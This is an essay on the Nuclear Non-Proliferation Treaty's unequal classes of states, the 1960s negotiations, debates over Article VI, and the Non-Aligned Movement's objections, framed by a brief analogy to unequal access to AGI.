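# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of states, the countries that stayed outside, and the question of unequal access to AGI

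## The treaty, its two classes of states and the terms used here

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and bring about nuclear disarmament. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 in London, Moscow and Washington and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* puts the membership at 191 states. No other nuclear arms control treaty has as many parties.

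The treaty divides these members into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are nuclear-weapon states. All the other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states, which have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors verify this. The five have made no such promise about their own arsenals. Governments usually guard their legal equality, so it is odd that nearly all of them have accepted a lower legal status than five others. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join. India and Pakistan have since tested and declared nuclear weapons, and most observers believe that Israel has them too.

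Why states accept or refuse the lower rank now matters outside the nuclear field too. Some proposals for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, borrow the treaty's design. Under these proposals, a few states would hold the most capable systems, and the others would forgo them in return for a share of the benefits.

### Whom each article binds

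The treaty has eleven articles, as printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Most of the argument about inequality concerns which articles apply to which states.

Article II contains the central prohibition, which applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. They may not receive nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices from anyone, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek or accept help in making them. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer such weapons or devices, or control over them, to anyone, and may not assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. The ban on assistance does not cover help from one nuclear-weapon state to another, provided that no finished weapon changes hands. No article grants the five nuclear-weapon states a right to nuclear weapons. Their arsenals are compatible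 with the treaty because Article II does not apply to them. Governments can therefore read the treaty either as licensing those arsenals or as tolerating them until disarmament.

Article III assigns verification to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The agency's safeguards are meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find on site. Every non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever it is, but the nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Safeguards that cover all of this material are called full-scope safeguards, as opposed to safeguards on a particular plant or shipment.

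As exporters, the nuclear-weapon states share a duty with the treaty's other parties. Under Article III.2, no party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed for processing or producing it, unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty leaves the detail of export policy open, and much of it now comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member governments are exporters that agree by consensus on rules for nuclear trade. The NSG has its own membership, and its decisions are not decisions of the treaty's parties.

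Article IV gives all parties the same "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they respect Articles I and II. It also commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, taking into account the needs of developing regions. This access to civilian technology is the main material benefit non-nuclear-weapon states receive for accepting the lower rank, but it can also make it easier for them to develop weapons. Anadolu Agency's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, called the right to this technology the regime's "Achilles' heel", because enriching uranium for civilian purposes is technically fairly close to producing weapons material.

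Article V, now mostly of historical interest, concerns nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Non-nuclear-weapon states could not own the devices, so the article promised them the benefits at the lowest possible charge, with nothing added for research and development.

Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. It binds "Each of the Parties", though many summaries present it as a promise by the nuclear-weapon states alone, since they have the arsenals to give up. It sets no deadline or warhead numbers and provides for no inspectors. Article III, by contrast, gave the original non-nuclear-weapon members 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements, which had to take effect within eighteen months of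 the start of talks.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2024) calls these provisions together the "Grand Bargain": no new nuclear arsenals, in return for access to peaceful technology and a promise to work towards disarmament. The word "bargain" does not appear in the treaty. It is a very widely shared interpretation, and it matters because a state that believes it made an exchange can complain that the other side has not kept its promises.

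Article IX.3 separates the two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Critics have called the date arbitrary. It fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so every government knew its class when it signed. Because the cutoff is in the past, no state can become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by building or exploding a weapon later. The definition does not depend on treaty membership either. China joined in March 1992 and France that August, but both had met the definition from the beginning.

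Changing the line between the two classes would be very hard. Under Article VIII, a third of the parties can force a conference on a proposed amendment, but approval takes a majority of all parties, or 96 of 191. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state and every party that was on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal was circulated. Some non-nuclear-weapon states therefore have a veto too, but only while they hold a seat, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states have a permanent one. Ratification must then meet the same requirements, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

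Article X treats both classes alike. Any party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are. The treaty's initial term was 25 years, after which a conference had to decide, by a majority of the parties and with no veto for the five, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. The non-nuclear-weapon states that joined early therefore accepted a lower rank that would later be reconsidered. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

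| Subject | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Making or acquiring nuclear weapons (II) | No prohibition | May not do so |
| Transfer and assistance (I, II) | May not transfer weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | May not receive weapons, or seek or accept help in making them |
| IAEA safeguards (III.1) | No duty | Must accept them on all material in peaceful activities |
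| Exports to non-nuclear-weapon states (III.2) | Only under safeguards | Only under safeguards |
| Peaceful nuclear energy (IV) | Equal right | Equal right, within the limits of Article II |
| Disarmament negotiations (VI) | Duty to pursue them in good faith | Same duty |
| Amending the treaty (VIII) | Permanent veto for each | Veto only while on the IAEA Board |
| Withdrawal (X.1) | Three months' notice, with reasons | Same |
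| Vote on extension in 1995 (X.2) | One vote each, no veto | One vote each, no veto |

Much of the treaty's text applies equally to both classes of states. The unequal clauses concern possession, inspection and control over amendment, but they determine which states may have nuclear weapons.

### Members and non-members

The James Martin Center's list of 191 parties includes North Korea, with a note that the country announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives the number as 190, or 191 with North Korea. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet also counts 191 parties but lists North Korea as a non-member, which is inconsistent unless another state is counted in its place.

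The treaty has 191 parties if North Korea is still counted, a total that can be worked out from Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation*. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are outside the treaty, which leaves 189. The other two parties are the Holy See and Palestine, which are not UN members.

There is no agreement on whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. The parties have never issued a statement that its withdrawal took effect, although the general view, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is that it did so on 10 April 2003. In a 2006 resolution, the Security Council told North Korea to abandon its weapons and act in line with the obligations of treaty parties, a demand that applies whatever its membership status. North Korea rejects any such obligation, and Blackburn (2026) reported in May that its UN envoy had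 again denied that the treaty binds it. By keeping North Korea on the list, the other parties avoid conceding that a member can arm itself and then leave, but the resulting membership figure makes the treaty look slightly more universal than it is.

South Sudan became independent only in July 2011 and has no nuclear weapons, so its absence from the treaty has little bearing on the dispute over the treaty's two classes. The non-members that matter to that dispute are India, Pakistan and Israel. The Arms Control Association points out that they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, because none of them had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They would therefore have to give up their nuclear weapons to join.

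Near-universal membership also took a long time. Japan signed in February 1970 but did not ratify until June 1976. Brazil joined in 1998 and Cuba in 2002. In its first decade, the treaty was much less settled than the present membership total suggests.

### Formal inequality and inequality of power

Inequality is formal when the rules give different states different rights and duties. Inequality of power is a difference in what states can do under the same rules. Japan and Tuvalu are in the same class under the NPT, but Japan has far greater means to build nuclear technology. The United States and Japan are both rich and technically advanced, but the treaty puts them in different classes.

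The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, applies the same rules to every member. Its list of prohibitions opens with the words "Each State Party", as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints it, and bans all members from developing, testing or possessing nuclear weapons. Equal rules removed the objection about rank, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states has joined.

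The best-known case of formal inequality outside the nuclear field is the veto in the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can block a substantive resolution by voting against it, even if every other member supports it. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United Nations* records that representatives of 50 countries signed the UN Charter in June 1945, so, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many governments signed a document that ranked them below a few others.

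The permanent members of the UN Security Council are now the same five states as the nuclear-weapon states, but the UN Charter names its five, whereas the NPT sets a criterion with a cutoff date. The two lists did not match in 1968. The government in Taipei held China's seat on the Council, had no nuclear weapons and signed the NPT on the first day. The government in Beijing had tested a bomb in 1964 but had no seat. The veto gives the permanent members more say over collective decisions, while the NPT exempts the nuclear-weapon states from a prohibition that applies to the other parties.

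The same distinction applies to AI. If every country may build advanced systems but only two can afford to, the inequality is one of power. Tiered access, meaning rules that give different countries or users different rights to AI chips or models, is formal inequality when the tiers follow nationality. A state may find inequality of power easier to accept, since it can catch up in wealth or skill but keeps its formal rank until the rules are rewritten. This is roughly why the treaty's critics, including many members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), object to the rule as well as to the arsenals. NAM is a group of mostly developing states that joined neither Cold War bloc and negotiate jointly on disarmament.

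### What "sustainable" means for an unequal treaty

An unequal arrangement can remain formally in force long after it has stopped working. A more useful test of whether it is sustainable is whether its members stay, the number of outsiders does not grow, and both classes still obey the rules.

The first condition is the easiest to check. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. Iran has publicly debated leaving, but TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* quotes its foreign ministry's spokesman as saying that no such decision had reached the ministry and that Iran was still a party. Staying is weak evidence that a state is content with the treaty, because a government may stay if leaving would be dangerous or if membership places little burden on it.

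The second condition depends on how many nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. There are four: India, Pakistan, Israel and, on the usual view, North Korea. Together with the five inside it, that makes nine. President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. The low total is consistent with a treaty that works, but it does not show that the treaty was the cause, since alliances, expense and lack of interest could produce the same result.

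The third condition is the most disputed, because compliance means different things for the two classes. Non-nuclear-weapon states face a clear prohibition and inspections. Nuclear-weapon states are judged mainly by Article VI, which sets no schedule. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with it, because no agreed limits now constrain the American and Russian arsenals and no nuclear-armed states are negotiating reductions. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which advocates disarmament. The nuclear-armed states answer that any reductions must preserve strategic stability. Still, the absence of negotiations is hard to reconcile with Article VI's duty to negotiate.

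Failure to meet this third condition could eventually undo the first two. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed afterwards that the parties' legal obligations remained in force. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that she also warned the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep honouring non-proliferation if they did not themselves meet their obligations under Article VI.

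## How the unequal bargain was negotiated, 1961–1968

The first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty contained no duty to disarm. Scheinman (2021) notes that the non-nuclear states insisted on adding one to balance their own promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Whether the result can be called a bargain depends largely on what those states asked for between 1961 and 1968 and how much of it they got.

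### From the Irish resolutions to the drafts of 1967

The idea of the treaty came from Ireland, a small neutral country. Its Minister for External Affairs, Frank Aiken, steered three resolutions on the spread of nuclear weapons through the UN General Assembly in 1959, 1960 and 1961. O'Driscoll (2024), in *The Aiken factor*, describes his campaign as exceptionally tenacious. The Assembly adopted the third, Resolution 1665, unanimously on 4 December 1961. It called for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would keep control of them and would not pass on the information needed to make them, and all other states would neither make nor acquire them. These two sets of obligations became Articles I and II of the treaty.

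The inequality in inspection is just as old. In November 1961 an Irish diplomat told the US delegation that Ireland was redrafting its text to apply controls only to the non-nuclear states, because applying them to both groups had run into difficulty. Aiken offered the scheme as a stopgap to keep the danger of nuclear war from growing while governments built a better system of world security.

The negotiations took place in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. It had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned ones: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France never took up its seat, and China was not a member.

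For several years the main obstacle was a dispute between the superpowers about West Germany. The United States had proposed a multilateral force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members would own and crew together, and the Soviet Union thought it would give West Germany a share of control over nuclear weapons. Harries (2015) explains in *Disarmament as Politics* that serious talks had to wait until Washington and Moscow had dropped this plan while leaving NATO's existing nuclear arrangements in place. They did not finish doing so until late 1966.

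Meanwhile each superpower had put forward its own draft, in August and September 1965, and the other states used the General Assembly to set terms. Resolution 2028, the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1965), passed on 19 November without a vote against. It laid down five principles for the treaty:

- It should have no loopholes that would let any state spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly.
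- It should embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.
- It should be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular.
- It should have acceptable and workable provisions to make it effective.
- It should not impair the right of groups of states to set up nuclear-weapon-free zones.

The weaker states kept quoting the second principle, which allowed the two groups different obligations as long as these balanced, but did not define balance. The eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee had given their answer in a joint memorandum two months earlier. They wrote that measures against the spread of nuclear weapons should be "coupled with or followed by" tangible steps to halt the arms race and to reduce and eliminate existing stocks. A second joint memorandum, of 19 August 1966,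 listed possible steps, including a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. The phrase "coupled with or followed by" was loose enough to cover differences among the eight. Several wanted disarmament measures in the treaty itself, while others could accept a promise of them later.

Delegates in New York did not pretend that nuclear and non-nuclear states would have equal weight in the drafting. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965), a delegate said that any treaty would have to rest from the outset on agreement between the nuclear powers, with due consideration for the views of the rest. That is roughly what happened. Once the superpowers had settled the question of NATO, they spent most of a year consulting their allies in private, and on 24 August 1967 they presented identical drafts in Geneva. The non-aligned members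 had no text to work on until then.

### What the other governments changed

The August draft had a preamble and eight articles. Articles I and II already read much as they do today. Article III, on inspection, was blank because the superpowers had not agreed on it. Another article covered the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but disarmament appeared only in the preamble, as an intention. The preamble also dealt with the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. A preamble helps interpret a treaty but does not normally create duties, so the non-nuclear states concentrated on moving these promises into the articles and making them firmer.

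*Disarmament and Related Matters*, the chapter on these talks in the United Nations yearbook for 1967, lists the amendments that members proposed. The table shows the main ones alongside the outcome.

| Request | Made by | Outcome in 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the promises on peaceful uses and disarmament from the preamble into the articles | Mexico | Mostly granted, in Articles IV, V and VI |
| A separate article committing the nuclear powers to stop making nuclear weapons, cut stocks and finally destroy them | Romania | Refused; Article VI requires only negotiations |
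| Gradual extension of IAEA safeguards to the nuclear powers' civilian plants | Sweden | Refused; the United States and Britain made voluntary offers instead |
| A right for every party to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes | Brazil, India | Refused; Article V promises the benefits without the devices |
| An explicit ban on gifts of nuclear weapons and on partial ownership of them | United Arab Republic | Not added |
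| Security guarantees for states that give up nuclear weapons | United Arab Republic, Romania, Nigeria, India | Not in the treaty; a Security Council resolution instead |
| A limited term, after which each party could leave by giving notice | Italy | Granted in part: 25 years, then a collective decision |
| A review measured against the preamble as well as the articles | United Kingdom | Granted |

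Article VI came from a proposal that Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, introduced in September 1967. He called it an "imperfect obligation" but saw no alternative. He told the committee that demanding specific disarmament measures for the near future in the treaty would amount to opposing any treaty at all. India and Sweden, among others, had wanted a package of such measures, including a test ban and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain answered that insisting on this package would make the treaty impossible to negotiate.

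India kept insisting and did not sign, but Sweden gave way. In the last months of the talks Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, conceded that a legal duty to reach agreements was hardly workable. Harries treats this as the decisive concession, because from then on the negotiators argued about how to make a general promise credible. Sweden's amendments did tighten that promise. The January 1968 draft referred to ending the nuclear arms race and to "disarmament", and the final text adds "at an early date" and changes "disarmament" to "nuclear disarmament".

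The time limit owed more to America's allies than to the non-aligned states. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the West German chancellor, opposed an indefinite treaty, citing his responsibility to younger Germans. Italy's ambassador, Roberto Caracciolo, called a permanent treaty an "iron corset" and said Italy would prefer one of steel, which was at least flexible. The compromise included a time limit but not the exit Italy had proposed, which would have let any government leave at the end of the term by giving six months' notice. Under the final text, a majority decides whether to extend the treaty, and a state that loses the vote stays bound unless it invokes the withdrawal clause.

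The review conferences were presented partly as a way to press for disarmament. In talking points prepared in January 1967 for consultations with the West Germans, British officials described the review as a great concession. It would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear", who would have to account for themselves after five years. Later amendments widened the review to cover the purposes of the preamble and made it possible to hold one every five years. Myrdal asked what would happen if a review reached an unsatisfactory verdict. Sweden tried to make lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for withdrawal, but failed. A dissatisfied state at a review conference can only refuse to agree to the final document.

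The weaker states gained least on security. Romania wanted the nuclear powers to promise in the treaty never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them. Instead, the non-nuclear states received Security Council Resolution 255 of 19 June 1968, in which the Council welcomed the stated intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to help any non-nuclear party to the treaty that came under nuclear attack or threat. The three would act through the Council, where each had a veto, so the assurance was weakest if one of them was the aggressor.

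Revisions made in New York in late May 1968 strengthened the treaty's passages on peaceful nuclear technology, mainly to please developing countries. On 12 June the General Assembly commended the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. Brazil, France and India were among those abstaining.

### Why states that could have built a bomb accepted

Most of the 95 gave up little under the treaty, since they had neither the means nor the wish to build nuclear weapons. The harder cases were industrial countries that could have built them within years, and whose governments felt the loss of rank keenly. In March 1967 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked President Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, how consultations with America's allies were going. Rostow replied that it was hard to create a political setting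 in which nations appeared to accept "third-class nuclear status". Franz Josef Strauss, a leading figure on the right of the West German coalition, called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions".

West Germany still signed in November 1969, and ratified in 1975. It gave up less than Strauss's language implied, because it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. It also had American protection, and during the negotiations it pressed for a larger say in NATO's nuclear defence while calling for disarmament. American protection alone may not have been enough. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, which examines West Germany's interest in the bomb between 1954 and 1969, concludes that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally.

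Japan's position was similar. It wanted the superpowers' commitment to disarmament written into the treaty while it negotiated with Washington over the terms of American nuclear protection. It took six years to ratify after signing, which suggests that the decision was not easy. Italy, which had fought for the time limit, also delayed, and ratified in 1975. Signing committed these governments to less than it seemed to in 1968, because they could wait to see what their neighbours did before ratifying.

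Sweden did research towards a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s and formally dropped the option in 1968. Alliance protection cannot explain that decision, because Sweden belonged to no alliance. It probably cared more about keeping the rest of Europe from acquiring new bombs than about having its own. Fear that another European country would acquire one was widespread at the time. In the General Assembly's debates of 1966, according to the United Nations record, a delegate warned that West Germany might take the irreparable step of acquiring nuclear weapons. A treaty that bound West Germany and Japan was valuable to their neighbours, including those it also bound.

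The superpowers also bribed some of their clients and threatened others into signing, and these inducements seldom appeared in the public text of the treaty. Two states could therefore accept identical obligations under Article II and receive quite different things in return. West Germany had American troops on its territory and took part in NATO's nuclear planning, whereas a non-aligned state received only what the treaty and Resolution 255 offered.

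### The treaty as superpower collusion

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman build a general theory from this superpower cooperation. They combine two familiar accounts of the treaty, arguing that it has to be both a cartel whose leading members keep competitors out by force and a grand bargain that states join because it benefits them. Coercing every state that might want a bomb would demand too much of the superpowers, so most states have to comply voluntarily. But some will not, and the superpowers have to coerce those.

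The two parts support each other. A government gives up nuclear weapons more readily if it expects the superpowers to stop its rivals from getting them, since otherwise its restraint would leave it exposed. Each government that complies for this reason is one fewer for the superpowers to coerce, which keeps enforcement manageable. The superpowers must collude because each could gain by letting its own friends arm. Joint enforcement divides the burden and protects each of them from being exploited by the other.

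Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' interest in this arrangement to their experience with allies that had already acquired nuclear weapons. France became harder to manage inside NATO, and China broke with the Soviet Union. Their evidence is documents on how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and a data set of the superpowers' reactions when states failed to join or comply. They infer that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. This inference depends on their theory being right about what states would have done without the regime, which can't be observed directly.

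Leopoldo Nuti, in a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, objects that Coe and Vaynman's explanation of the superpowers' motives gives too little attention to the wider Cold War. He puts more weight on Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany and on the Soviet Union nearing strategic parity, which made both sides want to stabilise Europe. He disputes why the superpowers cooperated more than whether they did. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the Cold War's division into two camps gave states that held out against the treaty chances to evade superpower pressure. If so, the superpowers' collusion was incomplete, and Coe and Vaynman's theory accounts better for the allies that signed than for the states that stayed outside.

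The theory does explain the drafting, though. Washington and Moscow refused any amendment that would have limited their own arsenals or opened a legal path to new nuclear explosives. They conceded points that made voluntary compliance more attractive but required little of them, such as Article VI, the reviews and the technology clauses. The theory is less useful for explaining why non-nuclear governments cared so much about a promise to negotiate.

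### Whether disarmament was the price

Two schools disagree about what the concessions meant. William Walker, a British scholar of international relations, sees the treaty as a contract between the two groups of states. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes his view that the five nuclear powers held their weapons as "a temporary trust" and that disarmament was the lasting norm. Dan Joyner, an American law professor, goes further and reads the treaty as a quid pro quo with three equal purposes: non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament. The Arms Control Association's review of his book faults his selection of facts, but accepts that the nuclear powers' original drafts dealt only with non-proliferation and that the other two purposes came in when non-nuclear states joined the talks.

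Joachim Krause, a political scientist at the University of Kiel, calls this contract a myth of the liberal arms control community. As Hiemann and Köhler (2007) summarise his case in *Die nukleare Ordnung in der Krise*, Sweden, Brazil and India tried to bind the nuclear powers to disarm and failed. The negotiators settled on very vague wording to get a treaty at all, and a silent majority of states dependent on the superpowers went along with it. In his account, these governments followed their immediate national interests and shared no vision of a world without nuclear weapons. Michael Rühle, a NATO official, adds that Article VI played an insignificant part in the original members' decision to sign. He and Krause also think it is dangerous to read the treaty as a contract, because a would-be proliferator can then use the excuse that the nuclear-weapon states broke their side first.

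Christopher Ford, a lawyer who represented the United States on non-proliferation under President George W. Bush, replied to Joyner in *Misinterpreting the NPT* (2011). He points out that the prohibitions of the Irish resolution survive almost unchanged in Articles I and II, where they are clear and mandatory. The articles on peaceful use and disarmament are vague, and the drafters repeatedly rejected attempts to make them specific. Joyner had stressed that there would have been no treaty without those articles. Ford accepts that this may be true but denies that it proves much, because negotiators often include "feel-good palliatives" that require very little, so that a party that has lost on the substance can go home with something.

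That distinction is the strongest part of Ford's argument, and the drafting record mostly supports it. He is less convincing when he says the General Assembly's mandate concerned only non-proliferation. Resolution 2028 did describe the treaty as a step towards disarmament, which fits his view that disarmament was to come later. But it also required a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, which the nuclear powers could hardly have achieved only by promising not to give their weapons away.

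The best-known legal authority on the other side is the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, which gave an advisory opinion in 1996 at the General Assembly's request. The Assembly had asked only whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but the judges also addressed Article VI. They held unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. They read Article VI as an obligation to achieve a result, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, through negotiation.

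Ford had attacked this opinion in the Nonproliferation Review (2007) as legally ill-founded and useless for judging compliance. In his view, Article VI requires all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith but prescribes no particular steps. Ford notes that even Joyner concedes that the Court's interpretation has serious flaws. The problem is clear from the text, which contains the word "pursue" and nothing about concluding negotiations. It is clearer still from the record, since Myrdal, who wanted more than almost anyone, had accepted that states could not legally bind themselves to reach agreements. No state can guarantee a result that depends on the consent of others. *The Illogic of Zero* adds that the article does not rank its three subjects for negotiation.

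One argument for the Court's reading is that good faith has to mean something, since a state that negotiated for decades while making sure that nothing came of it would comply with the word "pursue" but defeat its purpose. The nuclear powers also spoke in 1968 as if they were taking on a real duty. Lowry's *Disarmament, the NPT, and Modernization* quotes the British minister Fred Mulley, who told the Geneva committee that January that his government accepted the obligation to take part in "the negotiations required by article six". Ford's reply, *Ford Responds to David Lowry* (2010), insists that requiring negotiations is different from requiring states to pursue them, but treats whether Britain was pursuing them as a question of fact. So even on his narrow reading, a government that refuses to negotiate at all can break Article VI. The Court's opinion was advisory and not binding, and the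 Court has never applied its reading to a particular state. When the Marshall Islands sued Britain over Article VI, the Court dismissed the case in 2016 because it found no existing dispute between the two.

The narrower reading is better as a matter of law. The non-nuclear states asked for disarmament as a condition of forgoing nuclear weapons, the superpowers refused, and the non-nuclear states signed anyway. They did not acquire a right to build weapons if the five nuclear states failed to disarm. Krause's account also fits the behaviour of West Germany and Japan, for which protection clearly mattered more than anything in Article VI.

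Disarmament mattered more in the negotiations than Krause and Rühle suggest. America's closest allies, who had no need of a pretext, demanded a commitment to it. The superpowers disliked the subject, yet they moved it from the preamble into an article and accepted regular reviews. Mulley himself told the committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last". In Harries's account, which fits most of this evidence, governments valued non-proliferation enough to accept an unjust treaty, but they needed to be able to tell their publics that the injustice was temporary. Some also wanted to keep a nuclear option open, and calling for disarmament was a respectable way to object to a treaty they disliked for other reasons.

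The contract reading, in which states promised to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for disarmament, cannot explain why so few of them treated slow disarmament as releasing them from that promise. What they gained was mainly their neighbours' abstinence, which the treaty continued to secure whether or not the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed. Article VI made this arrangement respectable by presenting the lower rank as provisional. The only fixed date attached to that claim was the end of the treaty's 25-year term, which the parties removed in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely.

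## The Non-Aligned Movement's charge of discrimination and the defence of unequal rules

Many states that joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states still object to their unequal status. Their largest caucus is the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members in the treaty submit joint papers to its conferences. Nearly all of the Movement's roughly 120 members joined the treaty and stayed, with India, Pakistan and North Korea the main exceptions. The charge of discrimination therefore comes mostly from states that still follow the treaty's rules.

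"Discrimination" covers several objections. A government that thinks it wrong for any treaty to give five states different rights wants the same rule for everyone. One that tolerates such a rule for a time but objects to its becoming permanent wants an end date. One that accepts the rule but complains that the other side has broken the promises it made in return wants only for those promises to be kept.

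### What the Movement objects to

The Non-Aligned Movement rejects the idea that the five nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons for good, but it seldom attacks the existence of two classes. Its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), delivered at the opening of that year's review conference, asked the four states outside the treaty to join without conditions as non-nuclear-weapon states, a request that presupposes the two classes. The same statement says that "Non-proliferation derives its legitimacy from the larger objective of nuclear disarmament" and that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. The Movement's *Désarmement nucléaire* (2025) calls indefinite possession incompatible with the integrity and durability of the non-proliferation regime.

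The Non-Aligned Movement objects mainly to the permanence of the treaty's unequal legal rights. It seeks a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons in phases and within a set time. InDepthNews (2026) reported that the 2026 conference's draft document no longer included the line saying that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

France objected to the inequality itself in the 1960s. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, quotes a note in which the French embassy in Washington complained that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest of the non-nuclear nations". But France already had the bomb and would have been in the treaty's privileged class, so it risked little by objecting.

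The Movement complains that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to disarm. It cites Article VI and more specific later commitments. At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps. An action plan followed in 2010. In its 2025 paper, the Non-Aligned Movement rejects any attempt to attach political or security conditions to these commitments. It singles out Britain's 2021 decision to raise the ceiling on its stockpile by up to 44 per cent as a clear case of non-compliance. The five nuclear-weapon states could meet this complaint by keeping their commitments, without amending the treaty.

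The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) gives the usual reply, that Article VI binds both classes and that disarmament has to leave the security of all states undiminished. The Movement accepts in its 2026 statement that the article binds everyone. The dispute is over whether a nuclear-weapon state may postpone disarmament by citing its security. The promise to disarm has little content if states may do this and each judges its own security. But without that exception, governments would have to disarm even when they believed it would endanger them, and few would.

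The Non-Aligned Movement also wants states that gave up the nuclear option to receive a binding promise that nuclear weapons will not be used against them. Romania tried and failed to get such a promise into the treaty. In a paper on these assurances, the Movement noted that the nuclear-weapon states had made unilateral statements but found no tangible progress towards binding commitments. The Movement is partly demanding better terms, but it also treats the promise as unfinished business from the 2010 conference.

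The Movement comes closest to asking for an equal rule on inspections. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025) calls on the nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards, and the Movement repeated the request at the 2026 conference. The inspections would verify that the five states do not help others to get weapons, provide baseline data for disarmament, and guard against the diversion of more material from peaceful uses to weapons. Their purpose would still differ from that of inspections in Indonesia or Egypt, where inspectors check that there is no weapons programme. Inspecting the civilian plants of a state that openly has nuclear weapons costs money and does little to detect a secret bomb, but that does not answer the argument about a baseline, since nobody can verify the elimination of stocks of unknown size.

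The Movement also fears that inspection is becoming more unequal, and it insists that voluntary measures must not become legal duties. The main such measure is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and places than ordinary safeguards do. Hiroshima for Peace notes that some governments will not cooperate on nuclear energy with a state that has not concluded one. Some exporters may therefore refuse to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state that meets every requirement of the 1968 treaty.

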